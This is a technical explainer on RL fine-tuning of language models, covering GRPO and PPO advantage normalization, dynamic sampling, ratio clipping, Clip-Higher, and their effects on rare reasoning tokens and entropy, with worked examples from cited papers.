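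DAPO handles such groups with dynamic sampling. The trainer keeps sampling responses to new prompts and discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong, until the batch is full of mixed groups. The discarded groups would have contributed nothing to the gradient, but they would have taken up places in the batch, making the gradient weaker and noisier. Adding dynamic sampling raised the score on AIME 2024 from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any single component. DAPO added this component last, on top of all the others, so the gain might be different in another order.

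If a prompt has a success rate of 0.001, dynamic sampling would discard 98.4% of its groups and fill the batch with prompts that the model solves some of the time. This makes better use of the batch, but it doesn't make the model produce the rare success more often. Dynamic sampling also usually filters by correctness alone, so it may discard the only group in the batch that contains a rare behavior if every answer in that group is correct.

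*Save Your Saturated Data* examines another remedy, adding artificial zero-reward responses to groups whose answers are all correct. Adding one such response to eight correct ones gives each correct response an advantage of 0.33 when the advantage is normalized by the sample standard deviation. More artificial failures would increase the advantage, but the paper concludes that a larger advantage doesn't improve performance.

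### Is the group mean biased?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, argue that GRPO systematically undervalues correct answers to hard prompts. They compare the group mean with the true success rate p, counting only mixed groups, which contain both correct and wrong answers, since no others produce an update. Suppose p is 0.01 and a group of 16 contains one success. The group mean is 0.0625, so before any division by the standard deviation, the correct answer gets an advantage of 0.9375 instead of 0.99, and each wrong answer gets −0.0625 instead of −0.01. Whenever p is below 1/G, where G is the group size, every mixed group has a mean above p, so the error always has the same sign. On easy prompts the error is reversed, and wrong answers get too small a penalty.

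The result is correct, but it matters less than the paper's title suggests. Over all groups, including those without contrast, the group mean is an unbiased estimate of p, as the paper says. Bay and Yearick give a useful identity here. Let b_i be the average reward of the other responses in the group, leaving out response i. Then:

R_i − μ = ((G − 1)/G) (R_i − b_i)

The baseline b_i, the mean reward of the other responses in the group, doesn't depend on the reward of response i, so it gives an unbiased gradient. Using the full group mean μ instead multiplies that gradient by 15/16 for a group of 16, which a slightly higher learning rate would make up for. Wrong answers to a hard prompt get too large a penalty in the few groups that also contain a correct answer and none in the many groups that don't, but the average penalty is correct. Discarding groups whose responses all get the same reward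 changes how much weight a prompt gets, but not the average direction of its update.

Dividing by σ makes the shortfall much larger. With the true mean and standard deviation, a correct answer with p = 0.001 would have an advantage of 31.6. In a group of 16, the cap limits it to 3.87. *Cord* (2026), which trains a different type of language model, avoids the division because the standard deviation depends on the reward of the response being scored, which means the usual proof that the gradient is unbiased no longer applies.

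Yang, Chen and their coauthors propose tracking the model's success rate across batches and giving more weight to prompts that are hard by that measure. This improved GRPO and several variants on five mathematics benchmarks. The gains don't show that the bias was hurting training, because extra weight on hard prompts could help for other reasons. But they are in some tension with Dr. GRPO, which reduces the weight on hard prompts, a change presented as removing a bias. Whether that weight is a defect depends on the goal. Dr. GRPO's weights suit maximizing the average success rate, but learning to solve problems that the model rarely solves may require giving them more weight.

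The unbiasedness argument also assumes that a response's reward doesn't depend on the rest of its group. Some developers deliberately break this assumption by adding a bonus for answers that differ from the others, so that the model keeps producing rare answers. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that subtracting the group mean then removes much of the bonus, because a different answer also makes the other responses more distinctive, which raises their rewards and therefore the mean. For a bonus based on pairs of responses, the fraction of the intended effect that remains is (G − 2)/(2(G − 1)), where G is the group size. This is zero for a group of two, 43% for a group of eight, and never more than half.

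Gao and colleagues tested this on survey questions, where the goal was to reproduce the spread of human opinion. With two samples per question, a 9B model trained with GRPO converged on the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. Their corrected estimator, which credits each response with its effect on the whole group's reward, reduced the error to 0.08.

### PPO's value model and batch-wide normalization

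PPO compares a response with the value model's prediction instead of with other responses to the same prompt. A single response can therefore have a nonzero advantage, and an outlier doesn't immediately change the baseline for other responses. But PPO also trains the value model on the outlier's reward, so later predictions may shift.

Fatemi and colleagues present this as an advantage of PPO on prompts where every response fails. When they trained a 1.5B model with GRPO on four olympiad problems it couldn't solve, the KL penalty was the only active term, and the shortest responses collapsed to fewer than 80 tokens. PPO kept updating the policy on such problems, but mainly made the responses longer. A perfect value model would predict the constant failure reward and leave an advantage of zero, so the updates come from the value model's errors and carry little information about how to solve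 the problem.

PPO implementations often normalize as well, but over the whole batch. The source code of verl, the open-source training library the DAPO team built its system on, computes advantages from the value model and then "whitens" them. It subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, both taken over all response tokens in the batch. Liu and colleagues note that batch-wide normalization is the usual practice in reinforcement learning and GRPO's per-question normalization is the exception.

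A batch is much larger than a group, so the cap on an outlier's normalized advantage is much higher. With 8,192 responses of equal length, the cap is √8191, or about 90. The table shows the earlier group of eight, with its −100 penalty, as part of a batch of that size, assuming that about half of the other responses in the batch are right, PPO's value model predicts 0.5 everywhere, and γ and λ are both 1.

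| Method | Right answers | Wrong answers | Response with −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.40 | 0.37 | −2.65 |
| Dr. GRPO | 13.1 | 12.1 | −87.9 |
| Group mean, batch standard deviation | 10.8 | 10.0 | −72.2 |
| PPO with batch-wide whitening | 0.42 | −0.40 | −82.5 |

Only PPO still penalizes the wrong answers in this group, because the outlier didn't change its baseline. It also penalizes the outlier about 31 times as strongly as GRPO does. However, the outlier raises the standard deviation of PPO's batch from 0.5 to 1.2, which shrinks the difference in advantage between right and wrong answers by a factor of 2.4 for every prompt. In GRPO, the outlier affects only its own prompt, but it shrinks the difference there by a factor of nearly 70.

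Software described as "GRPO" in a paper may use any of these formulas. The *GRPO Trainer* in Hugging Face's TRL library divides by the group's standard deviation by default. One setting turns this division off, and another uses the batch's standard deviation instead, as in the third row of the table. The trainer also logs the fraction of samples whose group had no contrast. verl also has a setting for the division, and its *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* page tells users to turn it off for Dr. GRPO.

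AReaL's *PPO, GRPO, and Related Algorithms* describes separate settings for the mean and the standard deviation, each of which can cover the group, the batch or nothing. NVIDIA's *nemo rl.algorithms.grpo* lists options for a leave-one-out baseline and upper and lower limits on the advantage. NVIDIA's library also includes dynamic sampling, which keeps only prompts with a nonzero standard deviation. For a rare behavior with an extreme reward, these settings can change the advantage by a factor of 30.

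## How ratio clipping limits a token's movement

The advantage determines how strongly an update pushes a token's probability up or down. Once the probability has moved too far in that direction from its value under the old policy, the clip sets the token's gradient to zero. The limits reset when the model samples a new batch.

### The clip as a mask

For each sampled token, PPO and GRPO take the smaller of two products, ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A. Inside the limits the two are equal. Outside them the second product is a constant, so the token has a gradient only if the first product is the smaller one. *KLip-PPO* (2026) works through the cases, which come to this:

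| Probability ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 − ε | Gradient raises the token | No gradient |
| Between the limits | Gradient raises the token | Gradient lowers the token |
| Above 1 + ε | No gradient | Gradient lowers the token |

Suppose "Wait" has an advantage of 1 and ε is 0.2. At a ratio of 1.3, the unclipped product is 1.3 and the clipped product is 1.2. The objective uses the smaller value, 1.2, which doesn't depend on the weights, so the gradient is zero. At a ratio of 0.7, the products are 0.7 and 0.8. The objective uses the unclipped 0.7, so the update still raises the token's probability.

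Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write the clip as a mask M that multiplies each token's term. The gradient of the clipped objective is then:

∇J = E { (1/|o|) Σ_t M_t ρ_t A_t ∇ ln π_θ(o_t | s_t) }

M_t = 0 if A_t > 0 and ρ_t > 1 + ε_high

M_t = 0 if A_t < 0 and ρ_t < 1 − ε_low

M_t = 1 otherwise

The original PPO uses the same ε for both limits, while Clip-Higher uses a larger ε_high. In both versions, the mask is zero only when the token's probability ratio has already passed the limit in the direction its advantage pushes it.

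Clipping is one-sided because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms. If updates on other tokens had lowered a rewarded token's ratio to 0.7, the clip function alone would leave no gradient to raise it again. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tested this clip-only version in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* and found that it performed extremely badly.

The mask is also all or nothing. At a ratio of 1.19 a rewarded token gets its full gradient, multiplied by 1.19, and at 1.21 it gets none.

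Schulman and colleagues tested the effect of clipping by training policies on seven simulated robotics tasks. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε = 0.2, 0.76 with ε = 0.1 and 0.70 with ε = 0.3. Without any clip or penalty it was −0.39, mainly because the score on one task was very low.

### Ceilings and floors

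The limits apply to a ratio, so the room a token has to move is proportional to its old probability. With ε = 0.2:

| Old probability | Lower limit | Upper limit | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.0012 | 0.0002 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 0.1 |

The examples of 0.01 and 0.9 come from *DAPO*. The upper limit of 1.08 for the 0.9 token has no effect, because a probability can't exceed 1. The same is true for every token that starts above 1/1.2, or about 0.83. *BandPO* (2026) points out that as the old probability approaches zero, so does the permitted increase.

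A limit on the ratio can therefore block a tiny change in probability and allow a large one. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. The increase is less than 0.01, but the ratio is 100, far above any usual limit. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 is a change of 0.19, yet its ratio of 0.808 is just inside the lower limit.

Rare tokens also reach their limits much sooner. In the three-token example, one gradient step with ηA = 0.1 raises "Wait" from 0.0100 to 0.0120, almost exactly its upper limit. If "So" were the rewarded token, the same step would raise its probability by only 0.2%. A penalty with ηA = −0.1 would lower "So" by about the same percentage, leaving it far above its lower limit of 0.72.

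At the limit, a token's probability grows by a factor of 1.2 per rollout step. To go from 0.001 to 0.5, it needs:

n = ln(0.5 / 0.001) / ln(1.2) ≈ 34.1

If a token's probability grows by a factor of 1.2 per rollout step, it takes 35 steps to rise from 0.001 to 0.5. With the upper limit of 1.28 used in *DAPO*, it takes 26. Falling back to 0.001 at a factor of 0.8 per step takes 28.

These counts assume that the model samples the token in every rollout step, that the advantage has the same sign each time, and that the updates move the token exactly to its limit. The first assumption is far from true for a rare token. If the model visits the context 16 times per rollout step, a token with probability 0.001 will take 63 rollout steps on average to appear once. The wait gets shorter as the token's probability rises and longer as it falls, so training has fewer chances to penalize the token as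 it becomes rarer.

The limits also apply to each token separately, not to whole behaviors. If a rare behavior requires three rare tokens in a row, and each becomes 1.2 times as likely, the behavior becomes 1.73 times as likely in one rollout step.

### An early diagnosis

Six years before *DAPO*, *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) described how clipping affects exploration. The paper studied a simplified PPO that chooses among a few actions with fixed rewards. Each time this PPO samples an action with a positive reward, it raises that action's probability straight to the upper clipping limit and lowers the other actions' probabilities by equal amounts to compensate.

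An action with probability π is sampled a fraction π of the time and gains επ each time, so its own samples raise its probability by επ² per step on average. With ε = 0.2, an action with probability 0.6 gains 0.072 on average, and one with probability 0.2 gains 0.008. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, the common action's gains can lower the rare action's probability by more than its own samples raise it, even if the rare action is better.

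In an example from Wang and colleagues, the best action has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.2, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.5 and a probability of 0.6, and a terrible one has a reward of −50 and a probability of 0.2. The expected probability of the best action falls to 0.176 after one step and to about 0.001 after six. They prove that this decline continues whenever the best action starts sufficiently less likely than the mediocre ones. They also ran this example and one with continuous actions from random starting points, and about 30% of the trials got stuck on an inferior action.

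The example exaggerates the problem for GRPO and for PPO with a good value model. It uses the raw reward as the advantage, so sampling the mediocre action always pushes its probability up. If the advantage subtracted the average reward, it would turn negative for the mediocre action once the model rarely chose the terrible one. The best action could then recover, but the model would still have to sample it, which could take a long time at a probability of 0.001. Wang and colleagues proposed wider limits for improbable actions, and several methods for language models have since adopted the idea.

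### When the clip has no effect

Every ratio is 1 at the first update on a batch, so the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same gradient. Clipping therefore has no effect if training makes only one update per batch, as in the original GRPO experiments.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making one update for each group of four or eight responses, with ε = 0.2, and logging every update in which a token's ratio fell outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. This never happened in the 27,500 updates of 55 early runs, and it happened in 1,057 of 434,000 updates (0.24%) in later runs. The count overstates the clip's effect because it ignores the sign of the advantage. Some of the early runs assigned rewards by coin flip and still improved the model's accuracy. Clipping can't have caused those improvements, although other researchers had suggested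 that it causes gains of this kind.

Clipping can therefore matter when training makes several updates per batch, when it uses responses from an outdated version of the model, or when the sampling and training software compute different probabilities.

Whether a token's own updates can gradually bring it to the clipping limit depends on how many times training uses each sample. Schulman and colleagues went through each batch several times, so a rewarded action's probability could rise a little on each pass until its ratio reached the limit. The DAPO team split each batch into sixteen parts and used each part for one update, so a sampled token contributes its own gradient once per rollout step. Any earlier change in its ratio comes from updates on other responses. Clipping can cancel the token's contribution, but it can't stop the update partway if the ratio crosses the limit.

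The order of the responses then affects which tokens lose their gradients. Tokens in the first part always get their update because their ratios are still 1, apart from differences between the two pieces of software. By the time the last part is used, fifteen updates on other responses can have moved its tokens' ratios past the clipping limit. A rare token that appears in only one of 8,192 responses may therefore lose the update from its only reward because that response came late in the batch.

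### Movement past the limits

The clip checks the ratio before an update but doesn't limit the size of that update. Suppose the reward for "Wait" were twice as large as in the earlier example, with ηA = 0.2. One step would raise its probability from 0.0100 to 0.0143, a ratio of 1.43. The clip couldn't prevent this, because the ratio was 1 when the software computed the gradient. It also wouldn't bring the probability back down afterwards, because a masked token has no gradient. The next batch would treat 0.0143 as the old probability, with a new ceiling of 0.0172.

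In simulated robot tasks, ratios can move far outside the clipping limits. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) reports ratios from about 0.007 to about 4.5 on a four-legged robot with limits of 0.9 and 1.1, even though the learning rate decreased during training. The range depended strongly on the number of passes over each batch. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang and colleagues used an upper limit of 1.2 and found ratios above 4 on almost all of their tasks.

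They identified one cause in the gradients of other samples. A masked token contributes nothing to the update, but the weights still move, and the token's probability depends on those weights. If ∇J is the gradient of the whole clipped objective, a small enough step pushes a masked token even further past its limit whenever:

⟨∇J, ∇ρ_t⟩ A_t > 0

The condition holds when the combined update points partly in the direction the masked token was already moving. This isn't unusual, because similar samples often have similar gradients. In a count over a million samples, Wang and colleagues found that it held for 25% to 45%, depending on the task. In a language model, rewards for "Wait" in other problems could raise the probability of a masked "Wait" in this way after its own gradient had dropped to zero.

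Momentum is another cause. Adam's running average usually spreads about 90% of a gradient's effect over later updates, so if clipping removes a token's gradient in the next update, most of the previous gradient's effect has yet to be applied.

The robot policies were small networks, and the 2022 runs started from a learning rate of 0.0003, compared with 0.000001 in *DAPO*. We should therefore not expect overshoot this large at every token of a language model. But the same mechanisms apply, and a small change in a rare token's logit is enough to move its ratio past a clipping limit.

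Clipping places no limit on tokens that the model didn't sample. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang and colleagues prove that with three or more actions, the KL divergence between the old and current policies can grow without bound while the sampled action's ratio stays within its limits. Their proof keeps that ratio within the limits while sending another action's probability to zero. That other action could be a rare token such as "Wait". If the model samples only "So" and "Then" in some context, clipping doesn't stop the probability of "Wait" from falling toward zero.

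### Noise from sampling and training software

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists reasons why the sampling and training software give the same token different probabilities even when the weights are identical. The two programs add up numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and they may store intermediate results at different precisions. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, a tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks are used, and the token's probability may then jump.

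Rounding errors change the ratios of rare tokens much more than those of common tokens. An error that raises a token's logit by e raises its log-probability by about (1 − π)e. With e = 0.2, the probability of "Wait" rises from 0.0100 to 0.0122, a ratio of 1.22, while the same error on "So" gives "So" a ratio of only 1.02. An error in a common token's logit also changes the ratios of rare tokens because the probabilities must sum to 1, so the error on "So" lowers the ratio of "Wait" to 0.83.

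Qi and colleagues measured these ratios on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, with identical weights in both pieces of software. The ratios varied widely for low-probability tokens and much less for high-probability ones, so a low-probability token can fall outside the clipping limits before training has changed the weights.

With clipping, such noise weakens updates that reward rare tokens more than updates that penalize them. Suppose the noise gives a token a ratio of 0.7 half the time and 1.3 the other half. If the token's advantage is positive, the clip removes the gradient at 1.3 and keeps the one at 0.7, which has a weight of 0.7, so the average weight is 0.35. If the advantage is negative, the clip removes the gradient at 0.7 and keeps the one at 1.3, so the average weight is 0.65. Without the clip, both averages would be 1.

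The uncapped side can also produce very large gradients. If a token has probability 0.001 in the sampling software and 0.9 in the training software, its ratio is 900. If its advantage is negative, its gradient is weighted by 900, because clipping limits only low ratios when the advantage is negative. (Li and colleagues give this example with the two probabilities swapped, which would make the ratio 1/900.) Such cases must be uncommon, because the average ratio over everything the sampling software might generate is exactly 1, so at most one token in 900 can have a ratio that high. But a batch contains millions of tokens, and a few such gradients could dominate an update.

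Many developers avoid noisy ratios by having the training software recompute the old probabilities. Every ratio is then 1 at the first update, but the recomputed probabilities still differ from those the sampling software used to generate the responses, and the clip no longer responds to that difference. Qi and colleagues tested this on a 1.5B model with 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve at least some of the time. A PPO-style method with recomputed probabilities collapsed. Their alternative to ratio clipping was stable with the sampling software's probabilities but collapsed with recomputed ones.

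It is less clear whether ratio clipping helps when the two pieces of software disagree. In the same tests, methods with no limit on the policy's movement also collapsed. But Li and colleagues found that adding PPO's clip to an unclipped method made training less stable on Qwen3-8B-Base. The gap between the two sets of probabilities grew, and the AIME 2025 score was lower.

### Which tokens reach the limits

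In *DAPO*, the tokens that reached the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. When Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO and Clip-Higher, the tokens that lost their gradients at either limit mostly had probabilities below 0.15. These tokens also tended to occur at positions with high entropy, where the model had several plausible ways to continue.

Part of this pattern is arithmetic. With an upper limit of 1.28, a token that starts with a probability above 0.78 can't reach the limit, because its probability would have to exceed 1. The averages are as low as they are because rare tokens also move faster and have noisier ratios. The averages don't show how often clipping affects tokens with probabilities of 0.01 or 0.001, which make up a small share of sampled tokens.

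Qi and colleagues also listed the 50 tokens that most often lost their gradients at step 50 of training Qwen3-4B-Base. In rewarded responses, where the ratio exceeded 1.28, the list includes "Wait", "Next", "Since" and "Instead", along with digits, mathematical symbols and "the". In penalized responses, where the ratio fell below 0.8, the list includes "However", "Thus", "So" and "Wait", along with commas and many short function words.

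They conclude that clipping interferes with tokens that are essential for reasoning. The lists are weaker evidence for this than they look, because they rank tokens by raw count. Digits, commas and "the" would be near the top of any count of tokens in mathematical text, and readers can't tell whether "Wait" loses its gradient unusually often without knowing each token's overall frequency. The list for rewarded responses also contains "spiral", which probably comes from a single problem and suggests that some of the counts are small. The lists do show that a token can be common in the language and still reach the clipping limits in contexts where the model assigns it a low probability.

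## Different limits for raising and lowering a token

With an ε of 0.2 in both directions, the clipping limits are 0.8 and 1.2, which allow a slightly larger proportional decrease than increase. If "Wait" reaches its upper limit in one rollout step and its lower limit in the next, it ends up with 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of its original probability. Twenty such pairs of steps would take it from 0.01 to 0.0044. With an upper limit of 1.25, the two moves would cancel. With 1.28, the value many developers now use, the same twenty pairs would take "Wait" from 0.01 to 0.016.

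### Clip-Higher

*DAPO* introduced the higher limit in March 2025 under the name Clip-Higher. In its first PPO and GRPO runs, entropy fell quickly, and the sampled responses to some prompts became nearly identical. *DAPO* raised ε_high to 0.28 and kept ε_low at 0.2, and its published curves show higher entropy with this change than without it. In later runs, a slow rise in entropy accompanied better performance, while very high entropy tended to bring gibberish and repetition.

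Clip-Higher had a small effect on accuracy. Plain GRPO scored 30 on AIME 2024, ignoring responses that hit the length limit raised the score to 36, and adding Clip-Higher raised it to 38. The last gain, two points, is less than one question on a 30-question test. Each score is an average over 32 attempts per question, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the differences between training runs. The paper reports no repeated runs. Later experiments added the remaining components on top of Clip-Higher, and none tested the final recipe without it, so Clip-Higher's contribution to that recipe could be larger or smaller than two points.

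For a token with probability 0.01, Clip-Higher raises the upper limit from 0.0120 to 0.0128, an increase of 0.0008. For a token with probability 0.5, the limit rises by 0.04, fifty times as much. The increase allowed before clipping is therefore still proportional to the token's probability, which is the problem that motivated Clip-Higher. Giving the token at 0.01 the same absolute increase that a token at 0.5 is allowed with ε = 0.2 would require an upper limit of 11 on the probability ratio.

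The extra room compounds over many rollout steps. But DAPO uses each response for only one update, so the higher limit only decides whether a rewarded token keeps its gradient when its ratio has already drifted to between 1.2 and 1.28. The effect of clipping therefore depends on which updates it removes and how those updates would have changed the distribution.

The team left the lower limit unchanged because it expected a looser limit to push rare tokens' probabilities to zero, leaving the model with fewer options to sample. If ε_low were also 0.28, a token that fell to its limit in each of ten rollout steps would keep 3.7% of its original probability, compared with 10.7% at ε_low = 0.2. The paper doesn't test whether a looser lower limit has the expected effect, but later experiments do.

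### What each limit does to entropy

Park and colleagues derived how the two limits affect entropy. In the tabular case, an update on a sampled token a changes the entropy at its position by:

ΔH ≈ ηA(Q̄ − Q_a)

Q_v = π_v(ln π_v + H)

Q̄ is the average of Q_v over the vocabulary, weighted by probability. The table shows the result for the three-token example, in units of η|A|.

| Sampled token | Probability | Entropy change if rewarded | Entropy change if penalized |
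|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 0.9 | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| "Then" | 0.09 | +0.37 | −0.37 |
| "Wait" | 0.01 | +0.23 | −0.23 |

Rewarding either of the less likely tokens spreads the distribution out, which raises its entropy, and penalizing either of them lowers it. Clipping prevents these changes by removing updates. The upper limit prevents a rise in entropy when it cancels a reward for "Wait", and the lower limit prevents a fall when it cancels a penalty.

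Adding up all the updates at a position, and leaving out a factor for how often the model visits it, gives:

ΔH ≈ η { U + p E[max(−A, 0)(Q̄ − Q_a) | ρ < 1 − ε_low] − q E[max(A, 0)(Q̄ − Q_a) | ρ > 1 + ε_high] }

U is the change that the updates would cause without clipping. p is the probability that a token's ratio is below the lower limit, and q is the probability that it is above the upper limit. As long as the tokens beyond the limits are rare, both averages are positive, so the lower limit raises entropy and the upper limit reduces it. Clip-Higher keeps entropy higher because it loosens the upper limit.

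The signs depend on a few tokens having most of the probability. The token "So" can't cross the upper limit and would have to fall to a probability of 0.72 to reach the lower one. The tokens that cross the limits are therefore mostly other tokens, for which Q_a is negative. In a uniform distribution, every Q_v is zero and clipping has no first-order effect on entropy.

Language models' token distributions usually have the required shape. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave its top token a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the proof applies only where the top token has a probability of at least about 0.986. Many positions qualify, but they have very low entropy, and Qi and colleagues found that the tokens that lose their gradients tend to occur where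 entropy is high. The proof therefore covers few of the positions where clipping matters most, and the evidence for those has to come from experiments.

### Tests with random and real rewards

Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with rewards assigned by coin flip. The advantages were therefore unrelated to the responses, so U averages to zero and the clip should be the only source of a steady change in entropy. With ε = 0.2 in both directions, entropy fell, so the upper limit had the stronger effect. Entropy rose when they removed the upper limit and fell when they loosened the lower one. It also fell in small Llama and OLMo models trained with random rewards and equal limits, so the effect isn't specific to Qwen.

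A control experiment repeated the test on a model with random weights, whose next-token probabilities are close to uniform. Ratios almost never left the usual clipping range, so ε was reduced to 0.02. Entropy then varied by about 0.00006 over 30 epochs. This agrees with the theory but is a weak test of it, because a nearly uniform distribution is close to maximum entropy, where small updates barely change entropy anyway.

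Park and colleagues suggest that falling entropy may be why some models get better at mathematics when trained on random rewards. If so, something besides clipping must also lower entropy, because Mao and colleagues saw gains without any clipping.

Park and colleagues provide the most direct evidence in another experiment, which used real rewards and the AdamW optimizer. At several stages of training, they applied one update to a 3B model and made four copies of the result. They then applied a second update that differed only in its limits: one copy had none, one had only the lower limit, one had only the upper limit and one had both. The lower limit raised average entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006, and the upper limit reduced it by about 0.0015. With both limits, entropy was about 0.0009 lower than with neither. These are the effects of a single update, and a training run makes thousands.

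Real rewards also reduce entropy by themselves, because training makes successful responses more likely at the expense of the rest. Removing the upper limit made entropy rise under random rewards but only slowed its fall under real rewards. Changing the limits can therefore delay entropy collapse without removing this cause.

A tighter lower limit should also keep entropy up. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with 15 combinations of limits, and entropy changed in the predicted directions. However, entropy exploded at all three values of ε_high when ε_low was 0.1, but not when it was 0.15. Across the 15 runs, those with higher entropy tended to have a higher Pass@32 (at least one success in 32 attempts), but entropy had no clear relationship with average accuracy.

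### Loosening the lower limit

Three groups have tested what happens when the lower limit is looser or absent, and their results seem to conflict.

| Experiment | Tokens affected | Only the lower limit loosened | Only the upper limit loosened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | All | Pass@32 falls from 53.5% to 50.2% | Pass@32 rises from 53.5% to 58.5% |
| BAPO, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | All | Worse performance, faster entropy collapse | Better performance, entropy holds up |
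| Qi and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Old probability below 0.1 | Fast early learning, then a decline | High entropy, little gain in learning speed |

Park and colleagues removed one limit at a time. Over three runs, accuracy averaged 38.0% with both limits, 38.2% without the upper one and 35.6% without the lower one. The gain from removing the upper limit is fairly clear. The loss from removing the lower limit is smaller than the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence by itself.

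*BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studied training on stale data, meaning responses from older versions of the model, and found that penalized tokens outnumbered rewarded ones and contributed more to the loss. Models fail often early in training and write longer responses to hard problems, so failed responses contain more tokens. Loosening the lower limit lets through even more penalties, and in the paper's test it hurt performance and made entropy fall faster.

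They also warn that penalized tokens with probabilities near zero can make gradients explode, because ln π goes to minus infinity. This argument is weak because, although ln π does diverge, its gradient with respect to the token's own logit is 1 − π, which never exceeds 1. The gradient is also multiplied by the probability ratio, which shrinks as the token's probability falls.

Qi and colleagues started from GRPO with Clip-Higher and removed clipping limits only for tokens whose probability under the old policy was below 0.1. Removing just the upper limit kept entropy high but hardly sped up learning. Removing just the lower limit made the model learn much faster at first, until entropy collapsed and the reward dropped. Removing both worked best, with fast learning and no collapse. They conclude that for rare tokens, loosening the lower limit matters more for learning speed than loosening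 the upper one, contrary to the reasoning behind Clip-Higher.

In all three experiments, entropy fell faster when only the lower limit was looser. The final outcomes are also more similar than they seem, since the fast start in the third experiment didn't last. The results differ on whether additional penalties on rare tokens can help at all and on how much a higher upper limit contributes.

The choice of tokens probably explains part of the difference. If the lower limit for all tokens were 0.6, a token could fall from 0.9 to 0.54 before losing its gradient, while a token that starts below 0.1 can never lose more than 0.1. Another test by Qi and colleagues suggests that the large falls are the harmful ones. A method without any limits collapsed in training, but it became stable when they blocked only the penalties on tokens whose probability had already dropped by at least 0.5. Such updates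 never made up more than about 0.5% of the total. Blocking penalties only after a drop of at least 0.8 didn't prevent the collapse. A token that starts below 0.5 can't drop by 0.5, so the harmful updates in this test all involved tokens that started with a probability of at least 0.5.

The baselines also differed. Park and colleagues started from an upper limit of 1.2, while Qi and colleagues started from 1.28, so Clip-Higher may have already provided most of the benefit before Qi and colleagues removed the limit. A base model such as Qwen3-1.7B-Base may also have more unwanted behaviors for penalties to remove than a model that has already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In BAPO's setting, stale data would make a loose lower limit riskier because ratios have more time to drift. The metrics differed too. Qi and colleagues compared training rewards, while Pass@32 depends more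 on how varied the model's answers are. No experiment has separated these explanations.

The entropy measurements by Park and colleagues help explain why removing both limits worked. The upper limit's effect on entropy was more than twice as large as the lower limit's, so removing both should leave entropy higher than ordinary clipping does. The model can then learn from the additional penalties without losing variety as quickly. But their measurements covered all tokens, and removing both limits would compare less favorably with a baseline that already uses Clip-Higher.

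BAPO adjusts both limits at every update. The upper limit ranges from 1.2 to 3.0 and the lower one from 0.6 to 0.9. BAPO raises them in small steps until rewarded tokens account for at least 40% of the loss. Raising them includes more rewarded tokens in the update and excludes more penalized ones. On a 32B model, BAPO scored 87.1 on AIME 2024 and 80.0 on AIME 2025, compared with 84.6 and 78.8 for GRPO. The gains on a 7B model were 1.6 and 3.3 points.

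### Protecting "wait" from penalties

Even a strict lower limit applies equally to every penalized token, whether it is a "Wait" that happened to come before an arithmetic error or a word that made no sense in context. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, published by a Tencent team in October 2025, argues that training should distinguish between these cases. It calls rare words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps" reasoning sparks, because they can start a new line of reasoning, and finds that GRPO gradually eliminates them from the model's low-probability options.

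The words don't disappear entirely. In a GRPO run on Qwen3-14B-Base, the model still wrote "wait" after 256 steps, but mostly where it gave the word a high probability. The team attributes this to excessive penalties, but the sampled probabilities alone can't confirm it, since rewards that turn an occasional "wait" into a reliable one would produce a similar pattern.

A general entropy bonus didn't solve the problem. It also made irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine" more likely in the middle of mathematical arguments. On Qwen2.5-32B, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 23.3% with the bonus and 48.6% without it.

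The team's alternative, Low-probability Regularization or Lp-Reg, adds a penalty for moving away from a filtered copy of the model's own distribution. To make the copy, it removes every token whose probability is at most 2% of the top token's and rescales the others to sum to 1. The penalty applies to a sampled token only when all of these conditions hold:

1. The token's probability is among the lowest in the batch. The cutoff is the lowest 1% of sampled tokens for the 14B model and 0.5% for the 32B model.
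2. The token survives the filter, so it probably isn't noise.
3. Its advantage is negative.

The filter relies on an observed difference in probability between useful and irrelevant rare words. Among candidates with probabilities below 0.1, words such as "wait" and "perhaps" had a higher average probability throughout training than words such as "cost" and "fine". The two groups overlap, so any threshold will misclassify some tokens.

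In the running example, Lp-Reg wouldn't protect "Wait". The top token, "So", has probability 0.9, so the threshold is 0.018, and "Wait" at 0.01 counts as noise. If "So" had a probability of only 0.45, the threshold would be 0.009 and "Wait" would pass. Lp-Reg therefore protects very rare tokens only where no token has a high probability, and it doesn't protect a rare behavior that begins where another token is nearly certain.

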